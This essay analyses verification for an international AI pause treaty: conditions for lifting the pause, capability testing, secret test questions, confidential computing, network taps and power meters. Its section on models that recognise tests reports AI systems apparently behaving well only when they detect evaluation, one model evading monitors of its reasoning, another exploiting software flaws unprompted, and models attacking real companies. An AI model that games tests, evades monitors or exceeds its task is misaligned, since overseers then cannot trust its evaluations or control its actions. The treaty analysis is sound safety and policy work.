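States that agree to stop for different reasons will disagree about when to start again. A government worried about loss of control will wait for proof that people can control the next generation of models. One worried about misuse may agree to resume once its hospitals and power grid are ready for attacks, and one worried about its rival may want to resume as soon as it has caught up.

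Scher and colleagues would keep the pause until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. That might require years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project under international monitoring. Governments could add requirements about unemployment or geopolitical instability. If a treaty included all of these requirements, the pause would continue until every one was met.

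Finke examines the choice more systematically, assuming a treaty between China and the members of NATO that limits training computation. He grades several kinds of "relaxation conditions", the conditions for raising the limit, on accuracy, verifiability and sovereignty. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop. Verifiability is whether everyone can agree that the condition has been met, and sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind.

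| When the limit rises | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, unless all parties agree | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
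| When research and society are prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Preparedness is the only condition with high accuracy, but it is harder to verify than a date. Finke considers asking a council of experts to judge it, but governments may weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being overruled. A narrower test would be easier to check but also easier to game. In one exercise he cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none managed to break through in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people did so within five days.

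Counting incidents has a different bias. Finke cites a database with 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 were attributed to malicious actors. A year with few incidents would therefore be better evidence about misuse than about loss of control, and a superintelligence might cause no incidents until it was too late to stop it. Someone could also cause incidents on purpose to prolong the pause. Even an accident like the test intrusions of 2026 could delay every country's return to development, which would give companies a reason not to report such accidents.

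Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

A state could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre, and the members need enough warning to stay ahead. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months to build, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, so he chooses four months. This notice period is shorter than most,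 at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

The derivation works for the limit Finke has in mind, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. It doesn't work for MIRI's limit, which a thousand existing chips could exceed in 12 days. It also assumes an outsider that must first build data centres. The United States or China would already have them on leaving, so other states would have only the notice period as warning. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before it leaves. These terms suit the loss-of-control aim and are much harder to abuse than Finke's, but they are also harder to accept, and a great power might refuse to join a treaty that it could leave only by disarming.

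The two proposals also differ in what happens when the parties disagree. Under MIRI's draft the pause continues, because any lasting change to the limits needs American and Chinese consent, so the government more worried about AI can prolong it indefinitely. Finke's pause ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it, which lets the government more eager to resume development end it by refusing. Finke notes that a fixed end date also encourages developers to prepare for it. They could spend the last year collecting data and planning enormous training runs, and the race might resume at a faster pace than when it stopped.

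### The request of 28 July 2026

Some of the people who would have to pause AI development have asked for a way to verify that others have paused. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes a conditional pledge from Anthropic. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if such verification systems existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

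On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They mainly ask Washington to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). They also say that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

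The signatories asked for the option of slowing down but did not call for a slowdown yet, so people with quite different policies could easily sign the statement. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the world will need to pace AI at some point if development accelerates enough. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei had called for tighter chip controls only the day before, so the Chinese government may doubt that the tools are meant for a common slowdown.

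Pacing AI development is also harder to verify than pausing it. Some development continues, so inspectors need to know how fast each side is going, not only whether it has stopped. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, lists three claims that developers might have to prove. The first is that certain chips are only running models, not training them, which requires relatively shallow verification. The second is that training follows agreed code and data, which requires very deep verification. The third is that a company's internal AI research uses a specific model that has passed certain tests.

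Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system to check such claims and has a commercial interest in the field. It says some tools can serve several rules while others work for only one, and it wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most. The July statement does not rank them. Engineers can start on the first claim without a ranking, but the third depends on what the tests measure and who may see the results.

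## Testing models for dangerous capabilities, and who may learn the results

If a treaty lets companies use only models that have passed certain tests, somebody has to run the tests and somebody has to receive the results. Developers already run such tests, called capability evaluations, and publish parts of them. An inspector would use the results to decide whether a model may go on sale. A rival government would use them to judge who is ahead, and a criminal could learn from some of them how to carry out an attack.

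### A test of hacking ability

ExploitBench is a public test in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's announcement of its latest model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100 percent. The earlier Sol model had reached 78.5 percent, according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). A perfect score on a public test may only mean that the model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with 20 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 became public between June and August, too late to be in the training data. Astra again did better than Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack without being prompted.

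An inspectorate could report such a test as a verdict, a score or a full transcript of what the model did. In the table below, a model fails if it can give attackers more help than the treaty allows.

| | What an ally learns | What a rival learns | What a criminal learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether to admit the model to its market, and whether to hurry with its own defences | Whether the other side has crossed an agreed line, but not by how much | Which model is worth stealing or tricking |
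| Score | Roughly how urgent its defensive work is | How large the gap is and, from repeated tests, how fast it is growing | Little more, unless testers publish a score for each type of attack |
| Full transcript | Which software to repair, and how the model went about the attack | Working attacks, and ways to get more out of its own models | Working attacks, with instructions |

The two unknown flaws show why the aims call for different readers. Preventing misuse is a reason to show that part of the transcript only to the maintainers of V8 until they have fixed the flaws, which OpenAI says it is disclosing to them. Researchers worried about loss of control would want many colleagues to read the same passage, because the model did something nobody had asked for. A rival government would learn from it that an American company can produce new attacks on one of the world's most widely used browsers.

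Delaying the transcript's release removes part of the conflict. Once users have installed the fixes, the transcript is much less useful to an attacker, but researchers can still learn from it. A rival watching for a decisive lead can't wait that long, but it mostly needs the score. The methods testers used to draw out the model's full capabilities are harder to release, because no fix makes them obsolete.

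The developer's own government may also want to hide a score that is high enough to alarm the rival or low enough to expose weakness. This hardly matters for commercial models at present, since companies advertise their scores. OpenAI even published its verdict that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Secrecy matters more for models that a company or an army has not announced, which are also the models the no-hidden-lead rule is meant to reveal.

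### What testers need to see

Testers who only type questions into a finished product can miss a great deal. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what outside evaluators may need. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, they need a version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. They also need a way to identify the version they test, or a developer could have one model tested and sell another. An arbitrary serial number might be enough to identify it, and would reveal nothing about the model itself.

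Testers may also need the training data. GPT-4 once impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams, but this is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings. Access to the model's weights and internal activity allows more powerful tests than reading its answers, and knowing how the developer trained the model helps explain its behavior.

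Developers have reasons to refuse most of this. Weights and training methods are among their most valuable secrets, and a description of the safeguards would help people get around them. Evaluators have secrets as well, above all their test questions. If P stands for what a party wants to keep private and R for what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when

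P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the model's developer each need something that the other wants to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that existing arrangements do especially little to protect the evaluator. A company that runs the model on its own servers can record every question. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, let OpenAI's o3 attempt only a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

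Outside testers can get deep access to a model where they and the developer trust each other. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testing organisation SecureBio received OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before release, in several versions, including one with no biological safeguards. In an early version with the external filters switched off, the model itself rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so testers who had seen only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

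An American company was sharing a hazardous model with specialists it had accepted as testers. A Chinese inspector who asked for the same version would be requesting a model that helps with biological work and never refuses. For the misuse aim, a tester from the developer's own country or an ally may do just as well. Testing for loss of control requires more access, because whether a model would resist correction may depend on its training history and on internal activity that doesn't show in its answers. It also benefits from many independent testers, since nobody yet knows which methods work. For stability, the rival needs much less access but must trust the result, and it has little reason to trust testers chosen by the other side.

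### Secret questions and published ones

A developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model on them. The score may then be too high if the developer wants the model to look capable, or too low if the treaty forbids the capability. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then the prover can't tell what the test is really for.

Harack and colleagues suggest that a verifier could include questions that reveal whether the prover's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn about a weakness in the prover's armed forces. The prover could demand a check of the secret test before running it. But the checking program might also have a hidden purpose, so it would need checking too, and so on without end.

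Their remedy is to make the infrastructure open and keep only the test content secret. Both states could examine the software and hardware that run the test, perhaps in a neutral data centre, and offer rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Neither state would ever show its own test questions to the other or to the public. The problem that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne describe would then apply only to those questions.

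Harack and colleagues suggest several ways to make secret questions less suspicious. Assessors from neutral states could read them. The verifier could declare the purpose and structure of its test in advance, and the assessors could swap some of its questions at random for public ones written for the same purpose. If the test then gave very different results, the declaration was probably false. States could also agree that any test they submit must undergo checks invented later, so that a state hiding a second purpose could never be sure it would escape detection.

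None of these suggestions ends the regress. A neutral assessor may leak what it learns. A state can prepare for any check it has already seen, so a revealed check is useful only once. The prover also keeps the right to refuse a test, and a refusal is ambiguous because an innocent government would also refuse in order to protect a military secret. Open infrastructure cannot settle a disagreement about the content of the tests. If an American test finds a Chinese model dangerous and a Chinese test finds it safe, neither government can show the other why without revealing its test questions.

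Testers can also guard against training on the test by using new questions, as OpenAI did with 20 recent browser flaws. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a biology test that does the same. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published, so no model could have memorised them. It then asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

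However, scores on small sets of new questions vary a lot by chance. If a model would succeed at 70 percent of such tasks in the long run, its score on a random set of 20 could easily be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. Repeating the same questions averages out the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't correct for a set that is unusually easy or hard. A small test may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but it is a poor way to measure a narrow gap between two countries' models, and replacing the questions each time makes it harder to tell whether the gap is growing.

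### What rivals could safely study together

Governments might trust each other's tests more if they developed them jointly. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four risks of such work. It could advance the most advanced AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. They weigh these risks for four areas of research and judge verification methods and shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

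Evaluations rank poorly mainly because they could help a rival. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques in a product. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to build that skill measure their progress. Tests of hacking may contain sensitive material, and joint exercises may give each partner privileged access to the other's models and systems.

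Research on verification is usually safer because it involves checking claims that someone has already made. Working out what data a company trained its model on is an open-ended investigation that could reveal anything, whereas checking the company's declaration that it used a particular dataset needs only a yes or no. Bucknall and colleagues compare such checks with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. They would develop the verification tools in public to reduce the remaining risk of backdoors.

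Protocols rank well because they mostly consist of common knowledge. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on a standard for protecting weights, without revealing how they protect their own. Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A shared computing cluster could train dangerous models as well as test them. But Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for evaluation software, such as Britain's Inspect, which probably exposes no national secrets. That supports the open half of Harack and colleagues' remedy, since it is the part rivals could most safely build together.

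The ranking is based on judgements about risk, not measurements, and it doesn't consider how useful each kind of cooperation would be. It also covers research, whereas treaty inspectors would test real models. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments against all evaluations. Rivals could start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content, and learn how to run a joint test before trying one on hacking. This would give them experience, but it would do little to reassure a government that fears a cyberattack.

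A treaty could use tests more modestly, to confirm what a state declares rather than to investigate its model. The state could declare that its model stays below an agreed score on an agreed test, and the verifier could confirm only that claim. The verifier would learn little beyond the declaration, which suits the release rule. How useful the confirmation is depends on how well the test measures danger.

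### Models that recognise a test

Harack and colleagues point out that even an uncompromised test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users often keep finding new abilities for months after release. A failed test is therefore good evidence that a model is dangerous, but the release rule depends on passed tests, which are weaker evidence that a model is safe.

A model's refusals can also make it look less capable than it is, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. On some biology tests, OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes and calls the result a conservative upper bound. This is sensible for the misuse aim because it errs on the side of caution, but it corrects only for refusals. The post also suggests that the adjustment may have produced the few large jumps in Astra's scores. A rival watching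 those scores for a sudden lead could therefore think a model had become more capable when it was only refusing more often.

Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. In October 2025, *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. About a year later, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than its predecessor, according to its system card, OpenAI's technical report of November 2026. Mowshowitz, who relays the finding, thinks GPT-6 Astra was already recognising tests without mentioning it, so counts of visible signs may underestimate how often models recognise tests.

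This matters most for the loss-of-control aim, where testers want to know how a model behaves when it believes the consequences are real. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, a hundred tests would have a 99 percent chance of catching it at least once. That chance would still be 95 percent if it recognised 41 percent of the tests, but only 22 percent if it recognised 95 percent of them. If it recognised every test, running more would not help. These numbers are illustrative, and a model that recognises a test may behave as it would anyway, but testers can't tell from a clean result whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

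A dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows how hard such results are to interpret. OpenAI gave the model difficult hacking problems that had a second, forbidden way to obtain the answer. Astra never tried it, whereas Sol did so most of the time. A critic argues in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that the set-up was probably easy to recognise as a test, and that in at least half of the cases Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. The result may mean that Astra behaves better than Sol, or that it is better at recognising tests. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The critic could make the argument only because OpenAI had published details of the test, which is a reason to open such tests to wide scientific scrutiny.

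Models can also mistake a real setting for a test. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models attacked real companies partly because they thought they were in a simulation. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that seems to think it is being tested would act differently outside a test.

Inspectors can read the model's written reasoning to find out what it believed, but Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests. Looking inside the model may work better, but it requires the deep access that developers and governments are least willing to give a rival. As ordinary tests become less reliable, verifying the loss-of-control aim requires more access, and each inspection puts more secrets at risk. Harack and colleagues mention capping models below the smallest size that could plausibly be dangerous as a way to rely less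 on tests. A cap would prevent many arguments about test results, but it has the same drawbacks as the training ceiling.

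## Checking compliance without revealing secrets

A verifier can learn whether a model passed a test without seeing the model. A program examines the model inside a sealed facility and reports only yes or no. The hard part is getting both governments to trust the process. The prover has to be sure that nothing else leaves the facility, and the verifier has to be sure that the program examined the real model and not a harmless substitute.

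In the ideal system, which Harack and colleagues call verifiable confidential computing, nobody else can tell what the prover computed, but the prover can choose when and where to show exactly and completely what it did. No known system achieves this, but they think existing and near-future hardware could come close for data centres, perhaps within a few years of serious effort.

Computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), so evidence of compliance has to be recorded while the chips are running. Enriched uranium, by contrast, stays enriched, and a nuclear inspector can measure it months later.

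### How a commitment works

A cryptographic commitment is a short string that ties a state to a file without revealing the file. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, such as 64 characters. Changing a single digit in a model's weights produces a completely different string. Nobody can recover the file from the string, or in practice find a second file that gives the same string.

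The state picks a secret random number r, combines it with the file x, and hands over the commitment c = H(r, x), where H is the hash function. A year later it can give r and x to a checking program, which recomputes c. If the result matches the original, the file is the one the state had a year earlier. The random number stops a rival from guessing x by hashing well-known datasets and comparing the results with c.

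A cryptographic commitment shows that a file hasn't changed since the commitment was made, but a state could commit to a forged log as easily as to a true one. The verifier therefore needs to know what produced the commitment, so both sides have to inspect some of the hardware.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a state claims that one of its data centres ran only an approved model in March. The check could go like this:

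1. The model passes the agreed tests, and both states keep a commitment to its code and weights.
2. Inspectors examine the data centre. They confirm which chips it contains, how they are connected, and that every cable to the outside passes through a monitored point. Cameras and seals then show whether anybody changes anything.
3. During March, the data centre keeps a full record of requests and answers. Monitoring hardware sends the verifier a commitment to each piece, so the verifier builds up a long list of strings that it can't read.
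4. In April, the verifier picks some of the strings at random. The prover sends the matching records and the approved model, all encrypted, to a second data centre in a neutral country.
5. The neutral data centre recomputes the commitments, which exposes any record or model that the prover has altered. It then runs the approved model on the recorded requests and compares the answers with the recorded ones.
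6. It announces whether they are consistent and deletes the data.

The sample can be fairly small. If an unapproved model produced 1 percent of the records, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it produced 0.1 percent, the verifier needs about 3,000 records for the same chance. The prover can't tamper with the sample in advance because it doesn't know which records the verifier will pick.

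Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that random checks suit treaty partners particularly well. A state that wants to cheat and stay in the treaty has to escape detection every time. Random checks will deter it if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds what it expects to gain. That reasoning is weakest for the no-hidden-lead rule, because a state that expects a decisive lead may not care much if others find out later.

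The neutral data centre is the most ambitious part of the scheme. Harack and colleagues imagine that both states would help build and guard it, and that nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory if someone attacked the building. Both would read the checking program before it ran, though the verifier could keep its test questions secret.

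Sometimes a person will have to examine the data because a program can't settle the question. Harack and colleagues suggest letting a human assessor study the data and send out one bit per judgement, meaning a yes or a no, perhaps using flags that both sides could watch from outside the building. But nobody can erase an assessor's memory. The strictest precaution they discuss is for assessors to live in isolation for years afterwards, which they concede would be unworkable in most cases.

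They also admit that the security problems of such a building have no publicly known robust solution. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more encouraging, describing a facility for running models that engineers could build today from proven technology if its operators accept fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. Those limits would be less of a problem for a verification centre than for a commercial one. But a verification centre would be harder to secure in another way, because two of the governments most capable of breaking in would be helping to guard it.

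Cankaya proposes running the checks in an isolated room at the prover's own site, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. An army would probably find that easier to accept than sending data abroad. But the verifier would have to trust a room on its rival's territory, so the design relies on guards and on several independently sourced machines that repeat the same computation and compare results.

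The same tools could stop a developer from using a new model, even in-house, between the end of training and the decisive tests. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that locks the finished weights with two keys, one from each state, so that neither can open the file alone. Once the model passes, the verifier hands over its key. The arrangement would also let the verifier hold back a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars whenever the two sides disagreed about a result. Harack and colleagues see that pressure as an advantage, but a government subjected to it might not.

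### Built into the chip or placed on the cable

Harack and colleagues compare two ways to produce the commitments in the third step. The first, confidential computing, is a security feature of recent AI chips, including Nvidia's H100. It seals off a program and its data, even from the machine's owner, and signs a certificate of what ran. The second is a network tap, a device on a cable that records or hashes the data passing through.

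| | Features built into the chip | Devices on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Whom both sides must trust | The chip's designer and manufacturer, which guard their methods closely | The makers of a much simpler device, which both sides can inspect or produce together |
| Time to deploy | Fairly quick on chips that already have the feature; several years for a new feature to reach enough chips | Perhaps months for the devices themselves; unknown for a large installation |
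| What the commitments cover | Code, weights and data on the chip | Data that passes the device |
| Main weak points | Hidden or accidental flaws, often impossible to repair after manufacture | Messages hidden in permitted traffic, and work whose traffic never reaches the device |

The chip gives the more complete view, but it is harder to trust. Harack and colleagues say an advanced chip is so intricate that nobody can examine its whole structure without destroying it. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of such security technology. If a serious flaw turned up in chips already in use, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

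Confidential computing already works between parties that trust each other reasonably well. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined used it to run confidential safety evaluations. The United States and China, however, would be relying on it to keep out each other's intelligence services, and Nvidia didn't design the version in its H100 chip to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

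A network device can be slower and simpler than an AI chip, so the two governments could have it made in an older factory that both watch. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, go further with a design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre leading to the verifier, so the prover receives an exact copy of what the verifier receives and can confirm that it consists only of the expected hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before either reveals one, so neither controls the result. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

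Their design is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the building, but it doesn't directly stop the work itself. For the stability aim, this may be nearly as good as stopping the work, because a secret model that can't leave a monitored building is much less useful in a conflict. It serves the loss-of-control aim less well, since people who fear an uncontrollable system would rather nobody trained it at all.

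More taps inside the building would help catch hidden traffic. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap between racks of chips can miss traffic that stays within one rack. However, taps deeper in the network carry more of the prover's secrets and cost more to install. Harack and colleagues suggest using chip features and network devices in parallel, so that a cheat would have to defeat two systems with different suppliers.

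### Power meters and repeated computation

The sample check in April shows that the recorded answers came from the approved model, but not that the chips did nothing else in March. Baker and colleagues divide uses into declared and undeclared, which makes it easier to see which tool to use for which question.

| Question | Possible tools | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report of declared work accurate? | Chip certificates, network taps, repeating random parts of the work | The prover forges records that pass the check |
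| Does the declared work obey the rule? | Agreed tests on sealed machines | The tests measure the wrong thing |
| Did a known data centre do undeclared work? | Chip certificates, network taps, power meters | Small jobs disappear within the margin of error |
| Do undeclared data centres exist? | Tracking chips from the factory, intelligence, informants | Nobody finds the chips |

A trusted machine can check the training or use that a state has declared by rerunning random segments and seeing whether the results roughly match. They may not match exactly, because two runs of the same model can differ slightly even when the state is honest, and a dishonest state could try to hide cheating within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state might be able to invent plausible records of work it never did, so the verifier needs further tests for forgeries.

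Power sensors can reveal undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list several warning signs: the declared jobs take longer than they should, the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of readings doesn't match. Very detailed power readings can leak secrets, but Harack and colleagues consider aggregated readings safe.

The usefulness of a power meter for checking compliance depends on its accuracy and on how strict the rule is. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and the verifier can use the meter to estimate their total work to within 10 percent. A hidden job on 10,000 chips might then go unnoticed, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s would exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 28 hours. The verifier would easily detect a project that used half the chips. The meter could therefore help enforce a high limit on training but not a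 strict pause.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses a method called DiFR to compare a model's recorded output with the output of a second run. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on memory wipes, which would erase anything a cheater had left on the chips.

A second project focuses on breaking such systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs ordinary workloads on them. The equipment must determine where the chips are, whether they did the job described in a signed plan, and which model they loaded. The institute runs the attacks and doesn't show Lucid its test plan in advance. Both have agreed to publish the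 results, including failures. The 18-month project's targets include estimating computation from power readings to within 10 percent and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips.

Lucid states that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale it from sixteen chips to a hundred thousand, and the equipment can't detect chips that it isn't attached to. Lucid also cites a progress report on the whole field, in which Amodo found that the algorithms for repeating computations had advanced a good deal. Amodo rated work on securing the machines that repeat them, making sure taps are properly installed, and physical audits as "not on track", and reported that attempts to break the recomputation systems had not started.

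Limiting the bandwidth between chips is a less ambitious method that has produced an encouraging result. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from running a model. To enforce a limit, the verifier needs to know only how much data moves and how fast, so it learns less than it would from a tap that records content. This could be enough for a rule that forbids all training in a data centre, but it wouldn't show whether the model running there was an approved one.

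*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives the least encouraging assessment. Its author would need to see at least one of three things before being confident that checks on running models would substantially slow hidden training. The verifier would have to account for more than 95 percent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or leave less than 0.01 percent of the output's capacity for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that did any of these. Lucid could meet its own 10 percent target for power readings and still be too imprecise to account for that much of the computation.

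The strictness of the third threshold makes a practical difference. If a data centre sends out a terabyte of answers a day and somebody can hide messages in 1 percent of it, they could smuggle out a stolen or secret model of one terabyte in 100 days. At 0.01 percent, it would take about 27 years.

A breakthrough in mathematics could make parts of this hardware unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about a computation is true while revealing nothing else. In 2025, Harack and colleagues and Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse considered such proofs too computationally demanding for wide use with AI. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the company has since made progress on proofs for large language models with a system called FlashProve. If these proofs came to need little computation, the prover could show that a particular answer came from the approved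 model without sending anything to a neutral data centre. But proving that the chips did one computation doesn't prove that they did no others, so checking the word "only" in the claim about March would still require taps, meters or something similar.

### Which conflicts the tools can remove

The tools are most useful where two aims conflict and compliance is a yes-or-no question, as with the release rule and the training ceiling. MIRI's draft would require an army to show its radar images to foreign inspectors to get a medium-sized model approved. A sealed check could let the army get approval without showing them the images.

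A tool that blocks much of the leakage might make a treaty possible even if some secrets still escape. In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, the two states could make a deal when the leak rate was 2, but not when it was 3.3.

The tools help less with the no-hidden-lead rule, because that rule exists to disclose what they would hide. In principle, both states could submit their test results to a neutral data centre that announces only whether the gap exceeds an agreed size, so neither would have to publish exact scores while the two were close. But announcing that the gap had exceeded the limit would still frighten the trailing state, and the comparison would cover only the models that each state had chosen to submit.

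This scheme can't find an undeclared data centre. A commitment is useful only if the verifier knows there was something to commit to, so finding hidden sites still depends on chip records, satellites and informants. Harack and colleagues also warn that their system can't by itself verify work that relies on outside tools, because data can enter and leave through them. That gap was tolerable when chatbots mostly answered questions, but it is large now that AI agents often work on the internet.

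Hiding a data centre's contents also doesn't hide its location. As a partial remedy for armed forces, Harack and colleagues suggest putting a small data centre in a shipping container. Both states would inspect it before its owner took it to a secret place. Sensors and a continuous encrypted connection would show that nobody had opened it, and if the connection failed for too long, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the sensor data might give clues to its location. The idea would also be hard to combine with Cankaya's system, which depends on guards and cameras at the site. Containers might work for a few military clusters, but a frontier training centre is too big to move in secret.

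The tools also cannot be used to determine which capabilities are dangerous. Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, leave that question out of their designs. A neutral data centre would run a test correctly even if the test were badly chosen.

Better evidence of compliance may worsen, rather than ease, the fear of concentrated power. A trailing state that receives reliable proof that its rival is obeying a nonproliferation treaty also has proof that the treaty is keeping the rival ahead. Verification hardware might still make it easier to compensate that state. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures, with a second processor that checks what the chips do and can block forbidden work. A leading country could install its model on such machines abroad. The host country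 would get private access that the supplier couldn't withdraw, and the supplier would know that nobody could copy the model or remove its safeguards.

Anthropic's foreign customers might have valued a guarantee like that in June 2026, when they lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the machines could stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months. The host's access would then be only as secure as its share of control over those updates. Even with a protected supply, the host would not be an equal, because it would still depend on a model that it could not build or change.

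### The sceptical case and the reply from layers

A sceptic can point out that each government would be trusting equipment from suppliers it has good reason to distrust. Chinese and American officials would each wonder what the other country's chip designers had hidden in the hardware. The monitoring devices might be worse, because a treaty would place them next to a state's most valuable models, and Baker and colleagues accept that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Much of the necessary engineering also doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

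One proposal is to make the devices simple, identical for both sides and open to public inspection. Each government could watch their manufacture, scan them, take a random sample apart and limit how much data they send. These precautions are plausible for a network tap but much less so for an AI chip with billions of parts, which is a good reason to begin with devices on the network.

Their broader reply is that no single method has to be perfect. They describe six largely independent layers. One is built into the chips, two are external devices (taps and sensors), and three rely on people (through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence). If three independent layers each had a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, they would have about a 97 percent chance together. That chance would be lower if the layers shared a weakness, such as a supplier that one government had infiltrated.

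If all three monitors watched only declared data centres, and the verifier had a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden one, the money for a fourth monitor would be better spent on searching for hidden sites. Extra monitors reassure the verifier, but they also give the prover more equipment to worry about and can bring back the leaks that the sealed checks were meant to prevent.

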